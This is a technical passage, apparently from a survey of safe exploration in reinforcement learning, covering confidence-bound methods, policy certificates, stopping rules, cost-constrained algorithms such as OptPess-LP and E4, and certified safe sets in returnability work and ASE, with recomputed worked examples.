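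The other version of MBIE puts an interval around each average reward and a region around each set of estimated transition probabilities. The agent then plans as if the most favourable probabilities in the region were true. Suppose it estimates that Side door leads to the unknown state with probability 0.03, and the region allows a total absolute error of at most 0.1 in the probabilities. The agent then moves 0.05 of probability from the familiar state to the unknown one, which raises the door's optimistic value from 5.508 to 0.9 × (0.92 × 6 + 0.08 × 10) = 5.688. If more data reduce the permitted error to 0.02, the optimistic value falls to 5.544.

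Russel's survey describes the same calculation in UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the best environment that is plausible given its data. The survey also covers planning for the worst plausible environment. If the set of plausible environments contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case value over that set is a valid L at the same confidence.

More recent algorithms fit the bonus to the action. Many of them build on UCBVI, a method from 2017 for problems divided into episodes of H steps. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, give the typical bonus as roughly

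√(variance × ℓ / n) + H² × ℓ / n, with ℓ = log(K / δ)

where K is the number of episodes and the variance is that of the next state's value. An action whose outcomes are all worth about the same has a small variance, so its bonus soon shrinks at the faster rate of 1/n.

### Certificates before each episode

UCBVI uses U to choose actions but doesn't output a bound on how far its policy may be from the optimum. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that before each episode, an algorithm should output an interval that contains the expected total reward of the policy it is about to run, and an upper bound on how far that policy falls short of the optimum. The motivating example is medicine, where a doctor could step in if the certified quality is too low for the next patient.

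Their algorithm, ORLC, calculates an upper and a lower value for each action from the same data. It starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards with

gap at this step ≤ 2 × bonus + average gap at the next step

so the gap at the start adds up the uncertainty the policy expects to meet on its way. That gap is the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate is valid, and the number of episodes in which the certificate exceeds ε is at most of the order of

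(N × A × H² / ε² + N² × A × H³ / ε) × ln(1/δ)

up to further logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. This holds for every ε at once. Older guarantees limited how many bad episodes there would be but gave no warning of which ones. Keeping a lower bound also made learning faster. A valid bonus needs an allowance for how far the optimistic values may exceed the true ones, and the observed gap supplies it, where earlier analyses had used cruder estimates.

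Dann and colleagues tested a variant for problems in which each episode comes with background information, such as a customer's history. They ran it for four million episodes in just one simulated environment, with 10 states and 40 actions, and changed the mix of customers halfway through. The policy's true shortfall jumped, and so did the certificates, although the algorithm never observes the shortfall. The correlation between the two was 0.94. For this variant, they proved a limit only on the sum of the certificates, which doesn't rule out large certificates recurring forever at increasingly long intervals.

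ORLC certifies the optimistic policy because that is the policy it runs. In the small example this is Side door, whose certificate would be 5.508 − 5.238 = 0.27. That is too large at ε = 0.2, although Work already qualifies with a gap of 0.108. At ε = 0.5 the certificate is small enough, but the policy it certifies goes through the door. A designer who wants the agent to settle on familiar behaviour should calculate L for the exploitation policy and compare it with U. The proof of the gap test holds for whichever policy is used to calculate L.

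A certificate concerns the expected reward, so a single episode can still go badly. It also doesn't restrict exploration. Dann and colleagues say they aim to show users the effects of exploration so that users can intervene. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a rule that practitioners should deploy a policy only once its certificate has fallen below the tolerance.

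### Knowing when to stop

The same gap can end the learning phase altogether. Researchers call this problem best-policy identification: the agent explores for as long as it needs, then returns one policy that must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, gave an algorithm for it, BPI-UCBVI, which consists of three rules:

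- **Sampling:** in each episode, follow the policy with the highest optimistic value.
- **Stopping:** after each episode, compute a bound B on that policy's shortfall, and stop once B at the start state is at most ε.
- **Prediction:** return the policy for which the bound met the test.

The bound comes from another backward calculation:

B at this step = 6 × √(variance × β* / n) + 36 × H² × β / n + (1 + 3/H) × (average B at the next step)

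The agent caps B at H, the largest total reward possible. The count n is the number of times the agent has tried the action at that step of the episode, and β and β* are terms that grow only logarithmically with n. The agent can compute the right-hand side from its own records, so it can run the test without V*. Ménard and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, B is a valid bound after every episode simultaneously. They also prove that if ε is at most 1/N², the agent stops after a number of episodes on the order of H³ × N × A × log(1/δ) / ε², up to logarithmic factors.

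The constant in that theorem is about 10¹⁵, but the agent never uses it and instead decides from its data when to stop. The constants inside B do matter in practice. With three states, two actions, episodes of ten steps and ε = δ = 0.05, the term 36 × H² × β / n for the first action must fall below 0.05 on its own, which takes about 4.6 million episodes however easy the environment is.

An older way to obtain a near-optimal policy was to run a learner with low regret, meaning a low total shortfall over all its episodes, and return one of its policies at random. Ménard and colleagues show that the number of episodes this requires grows with 1/δ² instead of log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability. Cutting δ from 5 to 0.5 per cent therefore requires a hundred times as much data.

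Zamir and colleagues returned to this older approach in October 2026 and repaired it. The factor ℓ in the usual bonus stays the same however often the agent has tried an action, so they replaced it with one that shrinks with each try. Their agent runs for a number of episodes fixed in advance and picks one of its policies at random. It repeats this a number of times proportional to log(1/δ), evaluates all the candidates and returns the best. For sufficiently small ε, and δ not exponentially small, the amount of data required matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor. Zamir and colleagues say no earlier method had achieved this.

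Their improvement doesn't work for the gap test, because the smaller bonus can let the optimistic value drop below V*. They control the average loss from this, which is enough for their theorem, but the first line of the gap proof requires U to be at least V* whenever the agent checks. Because the number of episodes is fixed, the agent also can't stop early in an easy environment. An agent that has to justify each switch from exploring to exploiting should still use the wider bonus.

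Two other papers adapt the stopping rule to different goals. The objective in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) is the logarithm of the average of e^(β × total reward), divided by β, where β now measures the attitude to risk. A difference in value then corresponds to a ratio between the averages. For positive β, which favours variable outcomes, the agent stops when the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the average is at most (1 − e^(−βε)) times the upper bound. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) uses a simpler rule for problems with sparse rewards. The agent stops once its bound on the error in its predicted distribution of paths falls to ε/2, which takes on the order of N × A × H² / ε² episodes.

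None of these rules finds the exact optimum. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that a rule with a tolerance can do so only if the agent is told the gap in value between the best and second-best policies, so that it can set ε below that gap. To find the exact optimum, Kone and Jamieson's *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the agent sample environments according to their probability given its data. The agent then decides whether to stop by checking whether its current plan is optimal in those environments. The proof assumes that only one policy is optimal.

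### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

All the methods so far direct the agent towards the states it has the least data on. An unvisited state at the bottom of a cliff has the same optimistic value as an unvisited state with high reward, so the agent will try to reach both. The upper bound U is a sound basis for deciding when to stop exploring, but a poor guide to where to explore if some states are dangerous.

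Adding a cost budget doesn't help if the agent is optimistic about costs as well. It assumes that untried actions have low costs and learns otherwise by exceeding the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists several such algorithms. For all of them, the guaranteed limit on the total excess cost grows with √K, as fast as the limit on lost reward.

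Their own algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimism for reward and pessimism for cost. Both corrections are multiples of the same error term w = √(Z / n), where Z is a logarithmic factor that depends on δ:

optimistic reward = average reward + a × w

pessimistic cost = average cost + (1 + H × N) × w

The agent considers only policies whose total pessimistic cost is at most the budget d. Among these, it uses linear programming to find the one with the highest optimistic reward, and runs it. An untried action has a high optimistic reward but also a high pessimistic cost, so the agent can take it only rarely. It can do so because policies may be random, and a policy that takes the action in one episode out of thousands has a low expected cost even under pessimistic assumptions.

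This construction creates a difficulty for the upper bound. If the optimal policy spends the whole budget, any surcharge pushes it over, and the agent excludes it. The best remaining policy might then look worse than V*, and its value would no longer be an upper bound. Liu and colleagues compensate with a larger bonus on reward:

a = 1 + H × N + 4H × (1 + H × N) / (d − c₀)

Here c₀ is the expected cost of a policy that the agent knows is safe before it starts. A mixture of the optimal policy and this safe one still fits the budget, and the larger bonus makes up for the reward lost by mixing. The closer c₀ is to d, the more of the safe policy the mixture needs, and the larger the bonus must be.

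The agent also needs the safe policy to get started, because at first the surcharges are so high that no policy passes, not even the safe one. The agent runs the safe policy to gather data until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy the agent runs has an expected cost above d. The total reward lost grows in proportion to √K / (d − c₀), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on K.

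The drawback is a very long wait before the agent can explore. Suppose Work is the safe policy in the small example, with a cost of zero, and d = 0.05. In a run of ten billion ten-step episodes with δ = 0.05, the agent repeats Work for about 5.2 billion episodes before it may consider any other policy. A budget of 1 would shorten this to about 13 million. At d = 0.05, the multiplier a is about 24,800, compared with 31 for the cost multiplier. These figures come from a worst-case analysis. A designer could try smaller corrections, but the proof would no longer cover them.

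*DOPE* (2021) keeps the pessimism about cost and the optimism about reward, and also lets the agent assume the most favourable transition probabilities that its data allow. At first, there may again be no policy that meets the pessimistic constraint, so the agent runs a safe baseline policy for a calculated number of episodes until one does.

If the agent knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, it can't guarantee zero violation from the first episode. For this case, Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which tightens the budget at first and relaxes it as data accumulate. They prove that the total violation stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But this total subtracts underspending from overspending, so an agent can go far over budget in early episodes and make up for it later. That may be acceptable when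 the budget is for energy or money, but staying under budget later doesn't undo an injury.

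## Exploring, exploiting and returning within a cost budget

E3 sends the agent into unknown states and does nothing to limit the harm there. E4, the extension by Bossens and Bishop, keeps E3's two plans, adds costs with a budget d, and gives the agent a third plan for returning to the known states. Throughout learning, the expected discounted future cost from every state the agent reaches must be at most d. Costs, like rewards, are never negative and have a maximum that the designer knows, c_max.

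### The Explore or Exploit Lemma with a budget

E3's lemma holds almost unchanged if V*_T is redefined as the highest T-step value among policies whose expected cost is at most d. From any known state, either some policy comes within α of V*_T in the exact known-state model, or some policy leaves the known states within T steps with probability greater than α / G. The new version adds that, in either case, the policy has a cost of at most d in that model.

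The proof needs one new step, which shows that the best permitted policy also stays within the budget in the known-state model. The model cuts each of the policy's paths short at the first unknown state, and since no cost is negative, this cannot raise the policy's cost. The policy is therefore a candidate for both alternatives, and Kearns and Singh's argument about the paths that stay in the known states and the paths that leave them applies to it unchanged.

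The new step also exposes a weakness in the known-state model, whose end state has no reward and no cost. Zero cost is the most optimistic assumption possible about the unknown states. A policy can use up the whole budget before it reaches them and still meet the cost limit in the model, with nothing left for the costs it incurs there. Most of E4's design addresses this problem.

### A margin for errors in the known states

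The agent plans with an estimated model over T steps, so its cost figures may be too low. Bossens and Bishop therefore give the known states a budget d'' below d, and the agent accepts a policy only if its estimated T-step cost is at most l = d'' − 2ε. The margin works as follows:

cost in the exact model ≤ estimated cost + ε ≤ estimated T-step cost + 2ε ≤ l + 2ε = d''

The first ε covers errors in the model and the second covers costs after step T. In E4, the tolerance therefore both limits the loss of value and sets the safety margin on cost, although rewards and costs may be unrelated.

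The margin can also exclude good policies. A policy is certain to pass only if its true cost is at most l − ε, or d'' − 3ε. To prove that the final policy is near-optimal, Bossens and Bishop have to assume that the best policy within this smaller budget is worth at most ε less than the best policy within d. They state this assumption in the proof but not in the theorem.

This assumption is strong in their worked example, where l − ε is 9 and d is 25. If every unit of cost added one unit of reward, the smaller budget would lose 16 units of value, when the tolerance is 1. They suggest raising d'' towards d once most states are known, and returning a final policy only then.

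### A policy for getting back

The third plan is the escape policy, which takes the agent from unknown states back to known ones. The name is a little confusing, because the "escape probability" is the agent's chance of leaving the known states.

The agent has little data on the unknown states, so it plans for the worst. It builds a model of the unknown states alone, in which every step costs c_max until the agent reaches a known state. For the transitions, it uses an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities that are consistent with its data and with whatever the designer knew beforehand. The escape policy must satisfy

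highest expected cost over the uncertainty set ≤ d'

where d' is the budget for this trip outside. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the true expected cost can't exceed d' either.

Bossens and Bishop conclude that the agent then spends at most T' steps outside, where T' is the number of full-cost steps that use up d'. That doesn't follow, because d' limits an average, and individual trips can last longer than T' steps.

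### When to stop wandering

An agent that headed straight back would learn very little, since the escape policy has no reason to try every action. E4 therefore lets the agent wander as in E3 for as long as it can still afford to return. After t steps outside, it switches to the escape policy if

cost outside so far + γ^t × (worst expected cost of returning after one more action) ≥ d' − c_max

The prediction allows for the worst possible next action as well as the worst transitions, because when wandering, the agent picks actions by how often it has tried them and ignores where they lead. Subtracting c_max from the budget covers the cost of the next action itself, so the agent turns back while it still has enough budget for one more bad action.

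### Safe return, and the size of the budget outside

After returning to a known state, the agent follows a safe-return policy for T steps before setting out again. This policy must keep the agent in the known states with probability at least 1 − δ, and its total undiscounted cost over those steps must be at most d_s − ε. Costs after those T steps add at most ε when discounted to the moment of return, so the expected cost from that moment is at most d_s, whatever the agent does later.

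With d_s fixed, the agent can work out how much it may spend outside. Suppose it took k steps to get from some known state to the first unknown one, at a discounted cost of C. Seen from that known state, the whole trip has to fit the budget:

C + γ^k × d' + γ^(k+1) × d_s ≤ d

The terms are the cost of getting there, the cost outside and the cost after returning. The agent solves for d' from each known state it visited recently and takes the smallest value, since the budget has to hold from all of them. The budget also has to hold from the first unknown state, so d' can be at most d − γ × d_s.

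### The algorithm step by step

E3 starts with no known states. E4 has to start with some, together with the budgets d'' and d_s, an uncertainty set and a safe-return policy. It then repeats this cycle:

1. From the estimated known-state model, compute an exploitation policy and an exploration policy, each with an estimated cost of at most l.
2. If the exploitation policy's estimated value is at least V* − ε, choose it. Otherwise choose the exploration policy.
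3. Follow the chosen policy for up to T steps. On entering an unknown state, even by accident while exploiting, stop, calculate d' and compute the escape policy.
4. Wander, checking after every step whether it is time to turn back.
5. Follow the escape policy until a known state is reached.
6. Follow the safe-return policy for T steps.

The pseudocode adds a state to the known set as soon as *one* action has been tried the required number of times, although the definition of a known state requires this of *every* action. Steps taken under the escape policy also count as tries, so a state on the usual route back could become known while its other actions have barely been tried. An implementer would need to make the agent check the count for the state's least-tried action instead.

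The other gap is in steps 4 and 5, which together run for at most T' steps. If the agent is still outside the known states after that, the pseudocode goes on to the safe-return policy, which is only defined for those states.

### Exploring first because V* is unknown

Step 2 is the ideal rule, which the agent can't run. In a comment on the pseudocode, Bossens and Bishop replace it with a relaxed version, in which the agent explores first and then exploits. This is E3's test without V*, with an escape probability threshold of ε / G. The constants in the version with V* need the same correction as E3's, because the printed error allowances use up the test's whole margin of ε/2. A sign error in the proof hides this problem.

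The budget also limits what the test can show, because the agent looks for ways out only among policies with an estimated cost of at most l. A policy costing more than l but less than d might leave far more often. If the agent exploits based on the test, its policy is near-optimal compared with the best policy of cost at most l − ε. Showing that the policy's value is also close to V* again requires the strong assumption about the two budgets.

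Exploring first is also worse in E4 than in E3, where it only wastes time. An E4 agent that already has a near-optimal policy keeps exploring outside the known states, and each trip may incur cost. The gap test would avoid some of these trips. Its upper bound still holds if the agent keeps the end state's cost at zero and considers only policies with a cost of at most d, because the best permitted policy is one of these.

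### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, E4 returns a policy whose value is at least V* − ε and whose expected cost is at most d. The theorem also bounds the number of steps and the computing time by a polynomial in c_max and the quantities in E3's bound.

The second part concerns safety during learning. The expected future cost is at most d with probability at least

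1 − (U × A × δ_ψ + δ)

Here U is the number of unknown states (no longer an upper bound on value) and A is the number of actions. δ_ψ is the chance that the uncertainty set for one state-action pair does not contain the true transition probabilities. The first term adds up this chance over all U × A pairs. The second term, δ, covers misleading estimates in the known states and a safe-return policy that leaves those states.

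The first term, U × A × δ_ψ, grows quickly with the number of unknown cthe agent starts with. Bossens and Bishop describe a grid of 100 cells with five actions and nine known cells at the start, which leaves 91 × 5 = 455 unknown cell-action pairs. To keep the term at 0.05, the probability that each set fails, δ_ψ, can be only about 0.00011. At δ_ψ = 0.01 the term is 4.55, which is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

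The proof also applies only to a single moment chosen in advance. A wrong uncertainty set stays wrong throughout learning, but every safe return adds a new chance of straying. If each return has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand returns is 63 per cent. A guarantee for the whole of learning would need a much smaller failure probability for each return.

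The claim about computing time depends on a planner that finds the best policy within a cost budget under worst-case transitions. Bossens and Bishop propose four candidates, but none has a complete proof for this problem. Their linear program assumes that the transition probabilities are known, so they advise against using it for the escape policy. They leave the full analysis of two dynamic-programming methods to later research. The last candidate adjusts a policy by gradient steps. Its theory guarantees only a local optimum, but they argue from general results on very large neural networks that the method can reach the global one.

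### The worked example, recomputed

Bossens and Bishop illustrate the budgets with c_max = 1, γ = 0.98, ε = 1, d = 25 and d_s = 5. They assume the agent can get from any state to any other in three steps on average. It must therefore have enough budget for four steps outside, one to wander and three to return.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon T | 50 × ln 50, rounded up | 196 |
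| Known-state budget d'' | 25 − 2 × 5 − 4 + 1 | 12 |
| Planning budget l | 12 − 2 × 1 | 10 |
| Smallest possible d' | 25 − 12 − 2 × 5 + 1 | 4 |
| T_min, the steps that use up a budget of 4 | 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … ≥ 4 | 5 |

The paper gives T_min as 3, but the definition gives 5, because four steps cost 3.88 and five cost 4.80. The example therefore meets the paper's requirement that T_min be at least 4, which a value of 3 would violate.

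Next, the agent takes nine steps through known states, with costs of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ½, 1, 1 and 1, and enters an unknown state. The tightest limit comes from the fifth of those steps. From there, the five remaining costs have a discounted total of 4.31, so

d' = (25 − 4.31) / 0.98⁵ − 0.98 × 5 = 17.98

The printed figure is 17.53, which results from discounting over four steps instead of five. This error is safe because it makes the budget smaller, so the rest of the calculation can use 17.53. The printed list of path costs matches neither 17.53 nor the correct figure because it uses γ = 0.9.

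At full cost, 21 steps outside come to 17.29 and 22 steps to 17.94, so the paper's T' of 21 is the largest number of steps that fits the budget. The definition in its lemma gives 22, the smallest number that doesn't fit, and an implementer should use 21. Bossens and Bishop subtract the three steps needed to return, which leaves 18 steps of wandering. Their stopping rule is slightly stricter and turns the agent back after 17 full-cost steps, because the predicted total is then 16.62, which is above d' − c_max = 16.53.

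The safe return then takes 196 steps. Even if the agent could start each new trip immediately, it would wander for only 17 of every 216 steps, or 8 per cent of the time. With just four states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1.8 × 10²³ visits to a state before that state counts as known.

The example also shows why T' doesn't limit individual trips. Suppose each step of the escape policy succeeds with probability 1/3, so that returning takes three steps on average, as assumed. After 17 steps of wandering, the agent can take four more without exceeding the budget. It fails to return in that time with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20, so about one such trip in five exceeds the budget even though the expected cost is 16.6, well within d'.

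### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption is that the environment has a small diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps the best policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. E4 requires the budget outside to cover this many steps plus one, all at full cost, even under the worst transitions in the uncertainty set.

Bossens and Bishop's grid world doesn't meet this condition. It has 10 × 10 cells, hitting a wall costs 1, and the budget d is 10. Getting from one corner to the opposite one takes at least 18 steps, so the budget would have to cover 19 steps at a cost of 1 each. They set d' to 5 and concede that the diameter is much higher. They argue that moves on a grid are reversible, so an agent that has gone a few steps out can come back in about as many. That's reasonable, but it replaces the diameter assumption with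 one that the theorem doesn't cover.

The agent cannot check either assumption in advance. Its data come from known states, so they don't show whether it can return from the others. In the worked example, the diameter is given.

The safe-return policy must exist for every known state, including those that become known later. In the worked example, it has to last 196 steps with a total cost of at most 4. This is easy for a robot that can stand still at no cost, but an aircraft in flight has no such option. The grid world includes a "stay" action to meet this requirement.

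The uncertainty sets are the hardest part, because they have to be small enough for some escape policy to pass and still contain the truth. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses a standard set built from data alone. After n tries of an action, it contains all transition probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

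√((2 / n) × ln(2^N × N × A / δ))

where N is the number of states. Two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than 2. For the grid world at δ = 0.05, the formula exceeds 2 until the agent has tried the action 40 times. Up to then the set rules out nothing, including the possibility that the action never leads back, and no escape policy can pass. Yet the agent needs an escape policy on its first step outside.

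Bossens and Bishop recognise this and turn to prior knowledge. In the grid world, an expert supplies five models, one for the interior and one for each wall, and allows actions to fail up to 10 per cent of the time, although the true rate is 5 per cent. They also suggest Bayesian sets, which combine a prior belief with the data. Either way, safety in the unknown states depends on prior knowledge of them. If the expert overlooks a pit, the uncertainty set doesn't contain the true model, and the actual δ_ψ isn't the small number the designer entered.

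Once the agent has collected data, the designer can relax some of the worst-case assumptions. For an action the agent has already tried a few times, the designer could replace c_max with the average observed cost plus an allowance for error. The agent could then explore for longer on the same budget.

### Evidence and later work

Bossens and Bishop ran no experiments and released no code. Two years later, Bossens wrote that keeping exploration safe in this way "comes at significant training costs" and had been studied only in theory. His 2023 paper instead aims for a safe final policy without requiring safety during learning, and it takes the uncertainty set as given from the start.

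It improves the planning. An earlier method looked for the transitions that were worst for either reward or cost. Bossens combines the two into a single quantity, reward minus a multiple of the excess cost, and trains an adversary that gradually shifts the transitions to minimize it. In tests on inventory management and navigation with disturbed transitions, using both changes together gave the best overall performance.

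Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, then proved how fast a method of this kind converges to the global optimum. When the method has to estimate values from samples, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes eight times as many. This partly provides the planner that E4 lacked. It doesn't help with exploration, because the proof assumes that learning can start from any state, which a simulator allows but a robot would first have to reach. The proof also assumes that, for every model in the uncertainty set, some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin.

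*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) puts the same planning problem in epigraph form, which turns the objective into one more constraint. For this problem, *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves that a policy doesn't need to depend on the whole history if the state includes an extra variable that tracks the constraint. E4's exploration and exploitation policies depend only on the ordinary state, so they can't switch to safer actions as costs add up.

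*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) shares E4's original goal of staying safe while learning, but uses a simpler way to return to safety. Its algorithm, SOOPER, explores optimistically with a learned model and switches to a conservative policy, supplied in advance, when a pessimistic prediction indicates that it should. The paper proves that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning and, unlike the E4 paper, reports experiments, on both standard benchmarks and real hardware.

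### What an expected-cost budget permits

Return to the side door from the first example, with γ = 0.9, and suppose that the unknown state behind it is a trap that costs 1 per step forever. Its discounted cost is 10. The agent falls into it with probability 0.03, one step from now, so the expected cost of using the door is

0.9 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.27

A budget of 0.5, applied from the start state, permits this. The agent gains at most 0.108 in value, and only if the trap gives the maximum reward at every step. About one agent in 33 never gets out and incurs a discounted cost of 9, which is 18 times the budget.

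The trap violates E4's budget, which must hold from every state the agent reaches, because the expected cost from inside the trap is 10. It also violates the diameter assumption, which rules out any state without an exit. The familiar state has no exit either, so the assumption strictly rules out the whole example, but the escape policy only needs a way back from unknown states.

But assuming there are no traps doesn't help an agent detect one. Suppose the designer sets d = 5 and ε = 0.2 and wrongly believes that the agent can return from behind the door in one step. The known-state model gives the door a cost of zero. The escape probability of 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.02, so E4 explores and sends the agent through the door.

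The budget d limits only expected discounted future cost and ignores costs already incurred, so it also doesn't limit the agent's total cost over its lifetime. In a million steps, the agent in the worked example could make about 4,600 trips of 21 full-cost steps each, for a total cost of nearly 100,000, while its expected discounted future cost never exceeds 25. This may be fine if the cost is wear that maintenance can repair between trips, but a discounted budget is the wrong measure for injuries or pollutants that accumulate.

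Bossens and Bishop suggest lowering the budget to d − 3S, where S is the standard deviation of the total cost, to make single runs less likely to cost more than d. If total costs follow a normal distribution, about one run in a thousand then exceeds d. For any distribution, at most one in ten does.

The proposed upper bound on S is unsafe because it counts only the randomness of the cost in a given state. Behind the side door the cost is always 1, so the bound is zero and the budget stays at 0.5. The variation comes from whether the agent falls into the trap, which makes S about 1.5. With the correct S, the budget d − 3S is about −4.1, which rules out the side door.

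The correct figure would often rule out everything else too. In the worked example, a cost between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5 per step, so S could be as high as 25, and the lowered budget, d − 3S, would be −50. Bossens and Bishop say E4 suits problems where going over budget is dangerous but usually not catastrophic. They say the agent needs a different algorithm if a single overrun is always catastrophic and the lowered budget leaves no room.

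## Exploring only where safety has been certified

E4 limits expected cost, so it may send the agent through a door that has a trap behind it. A stricter approach keeps the agent inside a safe set, which contains only the states and actions that the agent can show are safe, given its data and assumptions. The set starts small and grows as the agent learns. The agent may not test whether an action is dangerous by trying it, so it has to find out some other way.

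The agent is now compared only with policies that stay inside the largest set it could ever certify as safe, and V* is the best value among them. An agent within ε of this V* may still earn far less reward than one that risked leaving that set.

### A way back

R-max and most similar methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before such a method had explored much. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore permit only policies that preserve a way back, a property called returnability. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment, with probability 1 − γ at each step. A policy qualifies if some return policy then gets the agent to its home state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety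 level.

In the small example, home is the familiar state. The side door leads directly home with probability 0.97. If the state behind the door has no exit, the agent may use the door at a safety level of 0.95 but not at 0.98. If the agent gives that state an even chance of having an exit, the probability of getting home rises to 0.985, and the agent may use the door at either level.

The probability of getting home safely is easy to miscalculate because it depends on the agent's ignorance as well as on luck. Suppose one of two exits leads home, the other is fatal, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe route exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it. Averaging over the possible environments can also mislead. If a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, the average is a gate that opens on half of all tries. An agent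 that planned with this average would expect to get through eventually by retrying, even though there is a 50% chance that the gate never opens.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets the safety level is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for the general case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It plans with the average transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of them. The agent first finds the best policy for returning from every state, then the most informative exploration policy whose penalised chance of returning meets the safety level. In their grid tests, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, so the agent rejected some moves it could have made.

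They also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so any crater could trap it. They measured exploration by how much it reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the rover's height map.

| Safety level | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
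| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety condition learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning with averages and no penalty did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Among the rovers that kept a way back, those that accepted more risk learned more, and at a safety level of 1 the rover could not explore at all.

The safety level also covers only a single plan, not the whole of learning. In the pseudocode, the agent replans after every step and resets home to its current state each time. Each plan therefore gets a new allowance of risk, and these allowances add up, as the risks of E4's repeated safe returns do.

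For the same reason, Moldovan and Abbeel argue against defining safety by a list of safe states. Suppose that crossing an icy patch strands the agent one time in ten. Its chance of getting home is 0.9 after one crossing, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. At a safety level of 0.8, whether the patch is safe depends on how often the agent crosses it. The objection doesn't apply if the agent may take only actions that can't strand it, since repeating them adds no risk.

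### Safe-PAC-MDP and what it assumes

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) take this second route in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), learns about dangerous actions by practising similar ones safely. They compare this to a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers.

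The agent knows the rewards in advance, including the negative rewards that mark dangerous actions, but not where its actions lead. For example, it knows that hitting the ground is dangerous, but has to learn which movements make it lose its balance and inevitably fall. A set of state-action pairs is safe if none has a negative reward and every possible outcome leads to a state for which the set also contains an action. An agent that stays within such a set always has a safe action available.

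Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

- the agent never takes a dangerous action, at any step of an endless run;
- the number of steps on which it falls more than ε short of the best safe policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε, 1/δ and a few other quantities.

The printed definition has the inequality reversed and counts the good steps. The first condition is much stronger than allowing a small chance of danger at each step, which would make an accident certain in the long run. The "best safe policy" is the best policy that stays within state-action pairs from which the agent is certain to return to its starting set without danger.

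ASE meets the definition under five assumptions:

1. The agent starts with a safe set in which it can get from any state to any other.
2. The largest safe set, which it is trying to learn, has the same property.
3. These journeys don't take too long. Some policy completes each of them within a polynomial number of steps with probability at least one half.
4. The designer knows a number τ such that every outcome that can happen at all has a probability of at least τ.
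5. Whenever a safe action lies just outside the current set, the agent can find, inside the set, a close analogue of every unfamiliar step on some way back from that action.

The fourth assumption lets the agent rule out an outcome. Data alone can show that a fall is rare, but not that it is impossible. If the agent knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, and its estimates have a total error below τ, then an outcome with an estimate of zero can't happen. ASE requires an error of at most τ/2. If the door's 3 per cent is the rarest outcome in the small example, ASE's formula requires about 77,000 tries to reach that accuracy with a failure probability of 0.001, and halving τ quadruples the number of tries.

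The agent can't make those tries at the real door, so the designer supplies a rule that matches each pair with similar ones and a limit on how much their transition probabilities differ. The agent then transfers what it learned at the practice door and adds that limit to the error. The fifth assumption is that such practice is always available. Roderick and colleagues admit that this may seem stringent, but they need it because the best safe policy might pass through any part of the largest safe set. If the assumption fails, the agent may remain below the optimum forever.

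### How ASE chooses what to do

At each step the agent works through this procedure:

1. It plans a path to the goal optimistically, as in MBIE, and lists every state-action pair that the plan might use.
2. If its certified set contains the whole list, it follows the plan. If it is somewhere off the path, it first travels there through certified states.
3. Otherwise, it finds the places where the path leaves the certified set and traces where those actions could lead, first one step ahead, then two, and so on. When it comes to a pair whose effects are still too uncertain, it looks for analogues inside the certified set and goes to try them.
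4. If it finds nothing useful to practise, it marks those exits as unsafe and plans a new path.

Each observation can enlarge the certified set. The agent collects all state-action pairs with sufficiently accurate estimates and no negative reward, then removes those it can't reach, those it can't return from and those that might lead outside the set. Removing one pair may cut off another, so the agent repeats the checks until there are no more pairs to remove.

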